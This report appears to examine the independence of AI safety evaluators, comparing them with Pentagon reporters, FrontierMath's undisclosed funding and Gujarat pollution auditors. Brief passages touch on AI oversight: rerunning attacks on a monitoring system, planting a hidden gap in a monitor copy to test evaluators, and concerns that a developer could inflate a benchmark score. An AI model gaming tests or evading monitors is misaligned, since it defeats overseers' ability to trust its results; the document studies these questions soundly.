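The dispute over Pentagon press passes is the clearest example of vague terms. For decades, reporters needed a letter from an employer and a background check to get a pass. From the early 2000s, they also signed a one-page form with rules such as wearing the pass above the waist. Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out this history in *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026).

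Three reporters who had covered the Pentagon for decades, and some former officials, knew of no case in which the Pentagon had withdrawn a pass because of what someone wrote. The government went to court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but did not threaten their passes. Reporters kept publishing stories that defence officials disliked. So people who depend on a credential can write critically for a long time when the rules are clear and the institution has never used the credential against them.

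In October 2025, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced those rules. It could now suspend or revoke the pass of anyone "reasonably determined to pose a security or safety risk". Officials would decide case by case, on factors "including, but not limited to" unauthorised disclosure of classified or sensitive information. Soliciting such information could also count, and one example in the rules was a public call for tips aimed at the department's staff. Officials could suspend a reporter immediately, before a final decision.

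Before the rules became final, the Reporters Committee asked whether publishing protected information would, or only might, lead to the revocation of a reporter's pass. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that it "may", at the department's discretion. Receiving and publishing unsolicited information "would not normally, on its own" lead to revocation, but in "rare, extreme cases" it could count against the reporter. A defence reporter's job is largely to ask officials for unannounced information. Under these rules, a reporter could do that for a year without trouble and still not know whether the next phone call would lead to losing the pass.

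The Pentagon gave reporters until 15 October to sign a statement that they had read and understood the policy, though they did not have to agree with it. Of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association, only one agreed to sign (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*). Most of the others handed in their passes.

The *New York Times* sued the Pentagon in December. On 20 March 2026, Judge Friedman struck down the provisions it had challenged, finding that the Pentagon meant "to weed out disfavored journalists". He held that the policy was unreasonable, discriminated by viewpoint and gave no clear standard for withdrawing a pass, according to RCFP's *Federal judge* (2026). He ordered the Pentagon to restore the passes of seven *Times* journalists.

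The Pentagon responded with new rules that closed the reporters' workspace and required journalists in the building to have an official escort. In April, Friedman ruled that these rules violated his order, but an appeals panel temporarily let the escorts continue. The *Times* sued again in May. On 30 June, Friedman suspended the escort requirement for its journalists, as ABC News' *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy that NYT journalists be accompanied* (2026) reports. On 16 July, a divided appeals panel restored the requirement while the case continued. The panel thought the Pentagon would probably win on this point because an escort rule that applied to everyone was not harsh enough to count as retaliation.

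The last of these rulings matters for evaluators because retaliation is hard to prove when a host reduces access for everybody. A developer that disliked one team's report could shorten every team's next visit, and critics probably couldn't show that the report was the reason.

An escort also affects the people a reporter might talk to. An officer who would have spoken candidly in a corridor is unlikely to do so in front of a press official, no matter how brave the reporter is. The Pentagon had justified earlier limits on reporters' movement, in May 2025, as a way to reduce in-person "inadvertent and unauthorized disclosures."

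### What refusing together achieved

News organisations refused together, and so stayed free to put questions to officials without wondering whether each one broke a rule. Their joint refusal also made the policy's harm visible. If only a few had left, the Pentagon could have presented them as cranks, and their competitors would have gained from staying.

But the refusal did not make the Pentagon withdraw its rules. The Pentagon admitted a new press corps that it chose, which took over the space. The legal victories came from one newspaper's lawsuit, more than five months after the walkout, and Friedman's June order left unclear whether it covered anyone else. A joint refusal works best when the host needs the people refusing, and the Pentagon evidently thought it could do without them.

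It is harder to say what coverage the public lost. Both sides in the *Times* case accepted that reporters with passes could attend briefings called at short notice and ask follow-up questions, and that they could also talk informally with senior officials and their aides, which helped them get context and detail right and build trust. The organisations that left lost this access. The public probably lost more small corrections and explanations than large revelations, which often come from sources who would never talk in the building. The loss came at a bad time, since the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

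Nobody seems to have compared coverage before and after the walkout, as researchers did for embedded and unilateral reporters in Iraq. A study could examine how many named defence officials each story quoted, how often outlets corrected their stories, and whether the newly admitted press corps published anything the Pentagon disliked. If the new press corps published nothing unwelcome, that wouldn't prove its members were afraid, because the Pentagon had chosen them.

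The First Amendment helped the reporters because it limits what the government may do to its critics, but it does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI. Unless a contract or statute prevents it, a company can openly decline to renew an evaluator's access because it disliked a report. Evaluators therefore have more reason than American reporters to fear displeasing their host, and less chance of regaining access through a court.

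### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

The best-known AI case involves a developer's employees rather than an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals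 to METR.

The researchers gave different accounts of what they had been told, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected:

- Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it once she no longer needed it.
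- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about monitoring to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

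An outsider cannot tell which account is right. A company may legitimately fire someone who mishandles secrets, and an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something without permission. But OpenAI has not said publicly what Korbak should not have shared, so other employees cannot easily learn what they are allowed to share.

The case does not show that METR softened anything. METR had published its report on the break-in about five weeks before news of the dismissals, so the dismissals could not have influenced it. OpenAI also kept working with METR, and named it as one of four embedded assessors in November. Apollo's complaint about a narrowed assessment is closer to what the three had feared, but nothing connects it to the dismissals.

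The case does suggest that pressure can reach an evaluator through its sources. An OpenAI engineer who read about Korbak might answer METR's questions briefly and volunteer nothing. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three, because the engineer would know that a colleague had lost a job and believed METR was the reason, but not which rule that colleague had broken. The evaluator's report would then be honest but less informative. An evaluator might also stop pressing staff for details to avoid putting their jobs at risk, even if it had no fear of losing its own access.

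The three wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and communicated the dismissals was making current staff afraid to speak. This is some evidence of a chilling effect. But they had lost contact with the workplace by then and had a dispute with the company, so their account justifies looking into the question without settling it. A confidential survey of OpenAI staff who deal with assessors would be much better evidence.

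### A duty of confidence is different

Evaluators also stay silent because they have promised confidentiality. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, according to its 17 February 2026 description of its confidentiality measures. The system covers its relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as access to models.

The rules are strictest for unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may see the model's responses. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with people who already know which model it is. METR trains each new employee individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns staff that they can reveal a secret by confirming that METR does not have access to something, or by betting on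 a public forecasting site about a subject on which they have inside knowledge.

METR also limits what its staff may say about developers. They must not base comments about a company on non-public information, and should support any comment with public evidence and say that they have done so. They may say that a company's safety framework lacks a part METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at certain tasks. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as the claim that no company has anything close to a certain ability.

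Most of this is a duty of confidence, not self-censorship. METR decided what to protect before it knew what any particular evaluation would find. The rules cover good news as well as bad, so a researcher who privately learns that a model is safer than people think can't disclose that either. Without such rules, developers would show METR less, and METR would have less to report.

Evaluators who keep a developer's information confidential are still censoring themselves if they ask to publish welcome facts more readily than unwelcome ones. Suppose METR learns in confidence that one unreleased model passed a safety test and another failed it. METR must keep both results confidential unless the developer agrees to publication. If METR asked for permission to publish the pass but not the failure, for fear of causing offence, that would be self-censorship, even though it had kept every promise.

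A strict policy can still make self-censorship easier to miss. If only a few researchers may see an evaluation's transcripts, fewer colleagues can notice that the report omits something important. A METR employee who knows from private information that a company's public statement is misleading cannot correct it personally and has to persuade METR to do so officially. This keeps individuals from making careless accusations, but it also leaves the decision to the people most responsible for METR's relationship with that company.

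METR explained in its post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it asked people not to call the work auditing. By being open about these terms, METR kept readers from trusting the pilots too much. Because the agreements barred disclosure, we can't infer from METR's silence about its findings whether it feared losing access.

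### Finding what an evaluator left out

Omissions are hard to count because a finished report doesn't show what was left out. Someone who dropped a true criticism for fear of losing access has a reason to deny it, and may sincerely remember leaving it out because it seemed minor. The denials that Johnson and Fahmy collected from embedded journalists are therefore weak evidence against self-censorship.

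Survey researchers have a way to ask about embarrassing behaviour without exposing anyone, but there are too few evaluators for it to work well. Half of a group of evaluators would see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "I have left a true criticism out of a report to protect my access." If the first half averaged 2.0 and the second 2.3, the estimate would be that about 30% of evaluators had done this. But with 50 people in each half, and answers that typically varied by about one statement, the true figure could be anything from zero to roughly 70%.

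Records made at the time would be more revealing. Evaluators could log each fault when they find it, with the date and a guess at its importance, and later note why any fault was left out of the report. A trusted outsider could then compare the log with the published text and separate the developer's redactions from the evaluator's own cuts. METR writes a private report for each company before the public one, which allows part of this comparison. But the company reads the private report too, so an evaluator worried about losing access might have softened both.

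Another approach is to compare an evaluator's reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on models anyone can download. An invited evaluator normally sees more, so it should find more small faults. If it reported fewer instead, fear of losing access would be one plausible reason. Researchers could also check whether small criticisms become rarer shortly before an access agreement comes up for renewal, though a company that had fixed its faults by then would produce the same pattern.

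People who leave the field can also describe what they held back, if their confidentiality terms allow it. Kennedy wrote a memoir, but it wasn't published until 2012. Former evaluators could speak much sooner, though any who left on bad terms might exaggerate.

The reports published so far give some evidence against widespread self-censorship. METR's small criticisms of Anthropic, such as its objections to the wording of survey questions, are stronger evidence than Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI. An evaluator afraid of losing access would drop small criticisms first, but would probably still speak up about something as serious as the subject of Apollo's complaint. However, METR works with several developers, so losing access to one would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator that works with only one.

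## Whether outsiders believe findings made under such terms

Readers may not believe an evaluator even if it leaves nothing out. They can seldom check its findings, so they rely on clues such as who paid it and who gave it access, which can make them too suspicious or too trusting.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues measured excessive suspicion of company-funded research in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the rigour of the trial and its stated funder. The doctors noticed differences in rigour, but the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government had. Company funding reduced the credibility of rigorous and sloppy trials by a similar amount.

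People can also discount biased advice too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants guess the value of a jar of coins, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose that, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration, but they still did worse than guessers who had received no warning.

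### What the public made of embedded reporters

Most Americans liked the embedding programme of 2003, but there is little sign that it made them trust war coverage more. In March that year, Pew Research Center (2003) found that 58% thought it a good thing and 34% a bad thing. It also found that most of those who thought it a bad thing feared that reports would help the enemy. So at most about 17% of the public could have objected mainly because reporters were too close to the troops, which was the worry of media critics.

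About 75% of Americans rated coverage of the 2003 Iraq War excellent or good. For the 1991 Gulf War, under the pool system, Pew Research Center gives figures of 78% in January and 83% in March. Embedding put hundreds more reporters at the front but did not raise the rating. It may have stopped the rating from falling further, because Americans had become more suspicious of the press in general. In a July poll reported by The Washington Times (2003), 70% said powerful people and organisations influenced the press, up from 53% in 1985.

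In the March poll, 40% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the military's reports on the war, up from 29% in the Gulf War, while 30% had that much confidence in the media's. The Pentagon had hoped that independent witnesses would make its own account more believable. The figures are consistent with that, but the September 11 attacks and the early advance could also have raised confidence in the military.

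Opinions of the war seem to have affected trust only a little. At the end of the first week, 56% of the public and 60% of the war's supporters approved of the reporting, according to Fox News' *Poll country closely follows war news* (2015).

None of these figures shows whether audiences believed embedded reporters less than other reporters. In early April, a Pew Research Center survey of 912 people found that 30% wanted more coverage of ordinary soldiers' experiences and 28% wanted more about civilian casualties. In Lindner's sample of newspaper articles, embedded reporters wrote about soldiers' lives three times as often as they mentioned civilian deaths. Audiences may not have noticed this imbalance, because if they had, they would probably have asked for more about civilians than about soldiers. Many people also saw reports from Baghdad, though, and may have felt that these filled the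 gap.

### The *New York Times* looks back at its weapons coverage

Audiences may trust a report at first and turn against it once events prove it wrong. On 26 May 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, the editors of the *New York Times* acknowledged in a published note that some of the paper's coverage of the country's supposed weapons of mass destruction was "not as rigorous as it should have been". Several articles had relied on Iraqi defectors and exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and American officials who favoured war had eagerly confirmed their stories. The paper had displayed alarming claims prominently and sometimes buried later articles that cast doubt on them.

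One of the articles came from Judith Miller, who was embedded in April 2003 with an American unit searching for weapons. She reported on the front page that an Iraqi scientist had told the unit that Iraq destroyed chemical weapons and biological warfare equipment just before the war. The military did not let her interview the scientist or visit his home. She saw him only from a distance, as he pointed to places in the sand where he said material was buried. The military also made her wait three days to publish and checked her copy.

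Miller's article disclosed these restrictions, but the paper still ran it on the front page as important news. The editors' note said that the paper had never followed up on whether the man was truthful, and that he later described himself as a military intelligence official. Disclosing the terms was honest, but it could not make up for the failure to check his truthfulness. An evaluator that repeats a developer's private assurance runs the same risk, even if it labels the assurance as unverified.

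It is hard to measure how much trust the *Times* lost because of its weapons coverage. A year before the note, the paper had admitted that another reporter, Jayson Blair, had fabricated and plagiarised stories, which could also have damaged its reputation. But readers who learned in 2004 that privileged sources had misled the paper had reason to doubt its other articles based on similar sources, including accurate ones.

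### FrontierMath and the funder nobody named

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had a similar experience with FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability it announced in November 2024. Epoch described the test as a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems. Secrecy was part of its appeal, because a company that had the answers could inflate its score.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2% on Epoch's math benchmark. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

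That came out in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticized the secrecy. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or put them in common online editing tools. Many assumed that only Epoch would ever hold the full set. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not systematically and without naming the company.

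Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still being finalised, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

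Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake. He wrote on LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and what data OpenAI had, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch took more of the blame. It said the contract required permission to name OpenAI publicly but never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and the details of the deal.

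Critics then asked whether o3's score was genuine. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One of the contributors doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a company can gain from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and developing whichever scores best.

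Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's December score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score didn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, Epoch used a different selection of problems, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time. OpenAI may have reported the December score honestly, but by then many people had stopped trusting what Epoch or OpenAI said about it.

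Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish that information. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. Epoch's *Our funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. People still use FrontierMath. Our World in Data publishes the benchmark's scores, noting that OpenAI funded it and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

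A conflict of interest need not ruin a test if it is disclosed. One LessWrong commenter wasn't bothered by the funding or by OpenAI's access, but wrote, "What does bother me is Epoch concealing this information." If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement at the start, mathematicians who objected could have declined to contribute, and readers could have treated o3's score as OpenAI's own claim until Epoch checked it. Naming the funder in December wasn't enough, because access to the answers mattered most to the score. Epoch also lacked the right to explain the arrangement when it most needed to. An evaluator has to secure that right before it signs, while it can still refuse the contract.

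### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators in the company to test its models and their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic disclosed from the start that it will pay for this work directly, which is its most obvious conflict of interest of 2026. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the payment and notes that no company uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on a larger scale than Accenture.

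Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude, and that the two companies would invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new products for clients (Anthropic, 2025). The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day the evaluation was announced. Accenture does not meet the letter's condition that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

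The fee is probably a smaller problem than the wider partnership between Accenture and Anthropic. If Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Losing the fee would matter more to Faculty. The partnership creates a conflict of interest because a finding that Claude was unsafe could embarrass the consultants who had recommended it to clients. But those clients could also blame Accenture if it missed a serious fault, so it has a commercial reason to look carefully.

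Anthropic responds that it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying directly, but neither exists yet. It also says Accenture's business gives the firm useful knowledge of how large organisations use AI. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators are there to make its accountability easier to verify. These are reasonable grounds for starting now, and they explain why Anthropic is paying, but they don't explain why it chose a firm that also sells Anthropic's products.

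A reader doesn't have to ignore what a conflicted evaluator reports, but should treat praise and criticism differently. Suppose a neutral evaluator passes 90 of every 100 sound systems and 20 of every 100 flawed ones, while an evaluator keen to please passes 98 and 60. The numbers are invented. A reader starts by thinking that a system is as likely to be sound as flawed:

| Verdict | From the neutral evaluator | From the evaluator keen to please |
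|---|---|---|
| Pass | 82% likely to be sound | 62% likely to be sound |
| Fail | 89% likely to be flawed | 95% likely to be flawed |

A pass from an evaluator friendly to the company is weak evidence that a system is sound, but a failure is more convincing than one from a neutral evaluator, because a friendly evaluator rarely fails a sound system. If Accenture's evaluators ever publish a harsh report on Claude, readers should take it very seriously.

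### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic is an investor. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches its models had caused, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a purchase or a partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

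Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned down more than $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. Goodfire is evidently not desperate to please OpenAI, but its owners know that it may be worth that much to OpenAI again. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire could create the opposite incentive, since Anthropic might gain from an unflattering report on its main competitor. There is no evidence that either interest has affected Goodfire's work.

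OpenAI says openly that the work is mainly for its own researchers, who can use it to make models safer. This is a sensible way to use specialists, but OpenAI confuses matters by presenting all four organisations as there to "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. A reader could count four independent checks when one of them mostly serves OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so it accepts that evaluators' ties to the company matter.

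### Who the public would trust to test AI

Polls suggest that Americans don't much trust either companies or the government on AI. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a Gallup survey that year, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests, more than wanted the government or the companies to run them.

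These answers show what kind of tester people prefer, but not what they think of any actual tester. Both surveys came before Anthropic or OpenAI let evaluators work inside their offices. People who favoured independent experts may have pictured a university laboratory with its own funding, and might not consider a team independent if a developer had selected it and given it laptops. A better survey would briefly describe METR's and Accenture's arrangements in plain language and ask how much people would believe a favourable report from each.

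### Before relying on an evaluator's report

Readers should first check whether a report states the terms under which the evaluators worked. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks evaluators to publish their methods, the nature of their access and the broader conditions of the work. A report should also state who paid, what other business the evaluator and developer have with each other, and who could remove material, as METR did when it disclosed Anthropic's redactions. If a report omits this information, it is safest to give it about as much weight as the developer's own account.

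It helps to separate what the evaluator tested from what the developer told it. A report may present both with equal confidence, but only the test results are independent evidence. As FrontierMath shows, it also helps to ask whether the developer had the answers to the evaluator's tests beforehand.

Agreement between several evaluators is reassuring only if they worked from different evidence. Three teams that read the same files, chosen by the same company, could all miss the same thing. A record from outside the company, such as Hugging Face's timeline of the attack on its systems, can be more convincing than another team's endorsement.

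Readers also need to know which models and dates the verdict covers. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, covered the company's models only as of 15 July, so anyone citing it as reassurance about a later model would be going beyond what METR assessed.

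## Safeguards on selection, pay and length of stay

Readers can discount a report from an evaluator that the developer chose or paid, but it would be better if they didn't have to. Other fields have tried to protect watchers' judgment by changing who picks them, who pays them and how long they may stay. Most of these rules are based more on common sense than on evidence. The main evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

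### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical plant cost about 40,000.

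Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 240 plants continued as before and 233, chosen at random, followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
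- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

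Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but according to the colleges' readings only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

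The table gives the results for all the pollutants together. A standard deviation here is a measure of how much pollution varied between readings.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| How far auditors' readings fell below the repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit visits | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

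The new rules therefore cut false reports by about 80%, and plants polluted less in response. The drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, unless a plant was far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimated drop in pollution is also less certain than the drop in false reports, since it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

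Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The same firm's honesty could vary widely depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check. This matters for AI, where people often discuss independence as a question of which organisations are trustworthy.

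### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant under the new rules had a randomly assigned auditor, a fixed fee and repeat readings, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they thought some wouldn't work alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, they could keep looking for lenient ones. Repeat readings would be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

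There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. But the bonus started at all of these plants at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that their readings there might be checked too.

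The old rules already limited auditors to three years at the same plant, and false reporting was still widespread. A limit on length of stay is evidently not enough when the audited company still hires and pays the auditor.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly misreporting facts, and better incentives might work less well against capture, which the evaluator doesn't notice. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

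### Random assignment and repeat checks in AI

Gujarat could assign auditors because plants were legally required to submit an audit, and a plant that didn't could lose its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants in the sample submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer that embeds evaluators voluntarily could refuse any evaluator it hadn't chosen.

A voluntary version could still work if developers committed to it in advance. Several developers might agree on a list of qualified evaluators and let an outside body choose from it. A developer could object to a choice only by giving a reason, such as a security problem or a conflict of interest, and the body would publish how often each developer objected. This would stop a developer from quietly passing over the evaluator that had criticised it most.

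Random assignment would achieve less with AI evaluators because there are so few of them. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year, while only a handful of organisations have done embedded work at AI companies. A random draw from five evaluators with similar backgrounds would remove the developer's influence over the choice, but the evaluators might still share an outlook. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a company takes a lot of work, as it does when auditing its accounts.

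Repeat checks are easiest when there is a right answer. A second team could rerun an evaluator's attack on a monitoring system to see whether the monitor still missed it, but the rerun wouldn't show whether the evaluator was right to call the remaining risk low. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman that would suit such judgments better, in which whoever hires a watcher secretly changes something and sees whether the watcher reports it. A company's board could have someone hide a known gap in a copy of the monitoring system, which would be safer than weakening the live one. If the evaluator missed the gap, or found it and called it minor, the board would learn something about the evaluator's work.

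Checks would also have to cover a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. An audit team there with a full load of 15 plants made 45 visits a year, each with a 20% chance of a check, so it could expect about nine checks. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that published four reports a year would have a 41% chance of getting through the year without one. It would make sense to check at least one finding in every report.

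The engineering colleges that repeated the readings never audited plants of this kind, so they had no customers there to protect. A government testing institute could likewise check a sample of private evaluators' findings on AI, if the developer granted it access or the law required it.

### How evaluators are paid and what they refuse

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. Barnes wrote in a forum post that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR also turns down donations that those companies' employees make or direct. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

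Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, and says it generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. But it refuses pay that depends on what it finds. It also won't take other grants or investments from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in that company out of the evaluation.

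| Organisation | Main source of money | What it refuses | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Payment from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' staff | Access and free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Includes market-rate fees from those it works for | Pay that depends on findings, and other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Access and future contracts |
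| Transluce, for its OpenAI pilot | No fee from OpenAI | Not stated for the pilot | Access, computing and workspace |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | A fee from Anthropic | Not stated | Access, the fee and its other business with Anthropic |

Apollo's rule against pay that depends on findings addresses only the most direct kind of financial pressure. It would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could charge the same fee for every report and still know that harsh reports would lose it next year's work. METR refuses fees, which removes that financial pressure, but a harsh report could still lose it access. METR acknowledges that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the design of its four-company pilot. For example, it was one reason METR let companies withdraw without public notice.

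Refusing developers' money also makes it harder to hire. Barnes explains that assessing a developer's increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who understand current research, many of whom could work for a developer instead. METR has to compete for them with donated money. A less experienced evaluator with no financial ties might be more independent but miss more problems.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting on AI evaluations that would make these differences easier to see. The template covers how the evaluator was selected, its conflicts of interest, how it is paid and what incentives that creates. It also includes the time, money and computing available, so a reader could tell a team with six months and a large budget from one with a week and a few free tokens.

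### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and charities could also contribute.

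The amount should be affordable, since Anthropic already plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation. Developers would find it harder to give up choosing their evaluators. If a fund paid the evaluators but developers still chose them, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's central pool without random assignment, which the researchers there doubted would work.

A fund would also have conflicts of interest. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could stop paying, and the fund's managers might avoid evaluators who could provoke it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That might get the fund started quickly, but the nonprofit would need real independence from the forum. A legal duty to contribute, or several years of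 funding paid in advance, would better protect that independence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for arrangements that leave evaluators confident of their funding even when their findings are unflattering.

Insuring AI developers could give the insurer a financial reason to want accurate findings. Koivula and Tlaie use the German inspection associations known as TÜV as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that inspected and insured boilers. An inspector that also insures a boiler can lose money if it passes an unsafe one. Insurers could likewise charge lower premiums to AI developers that pass a credible evaluation. But Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurers would struggle with AI risks that are global and could affect many customers at once.

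### Rotation and cooling-off periods

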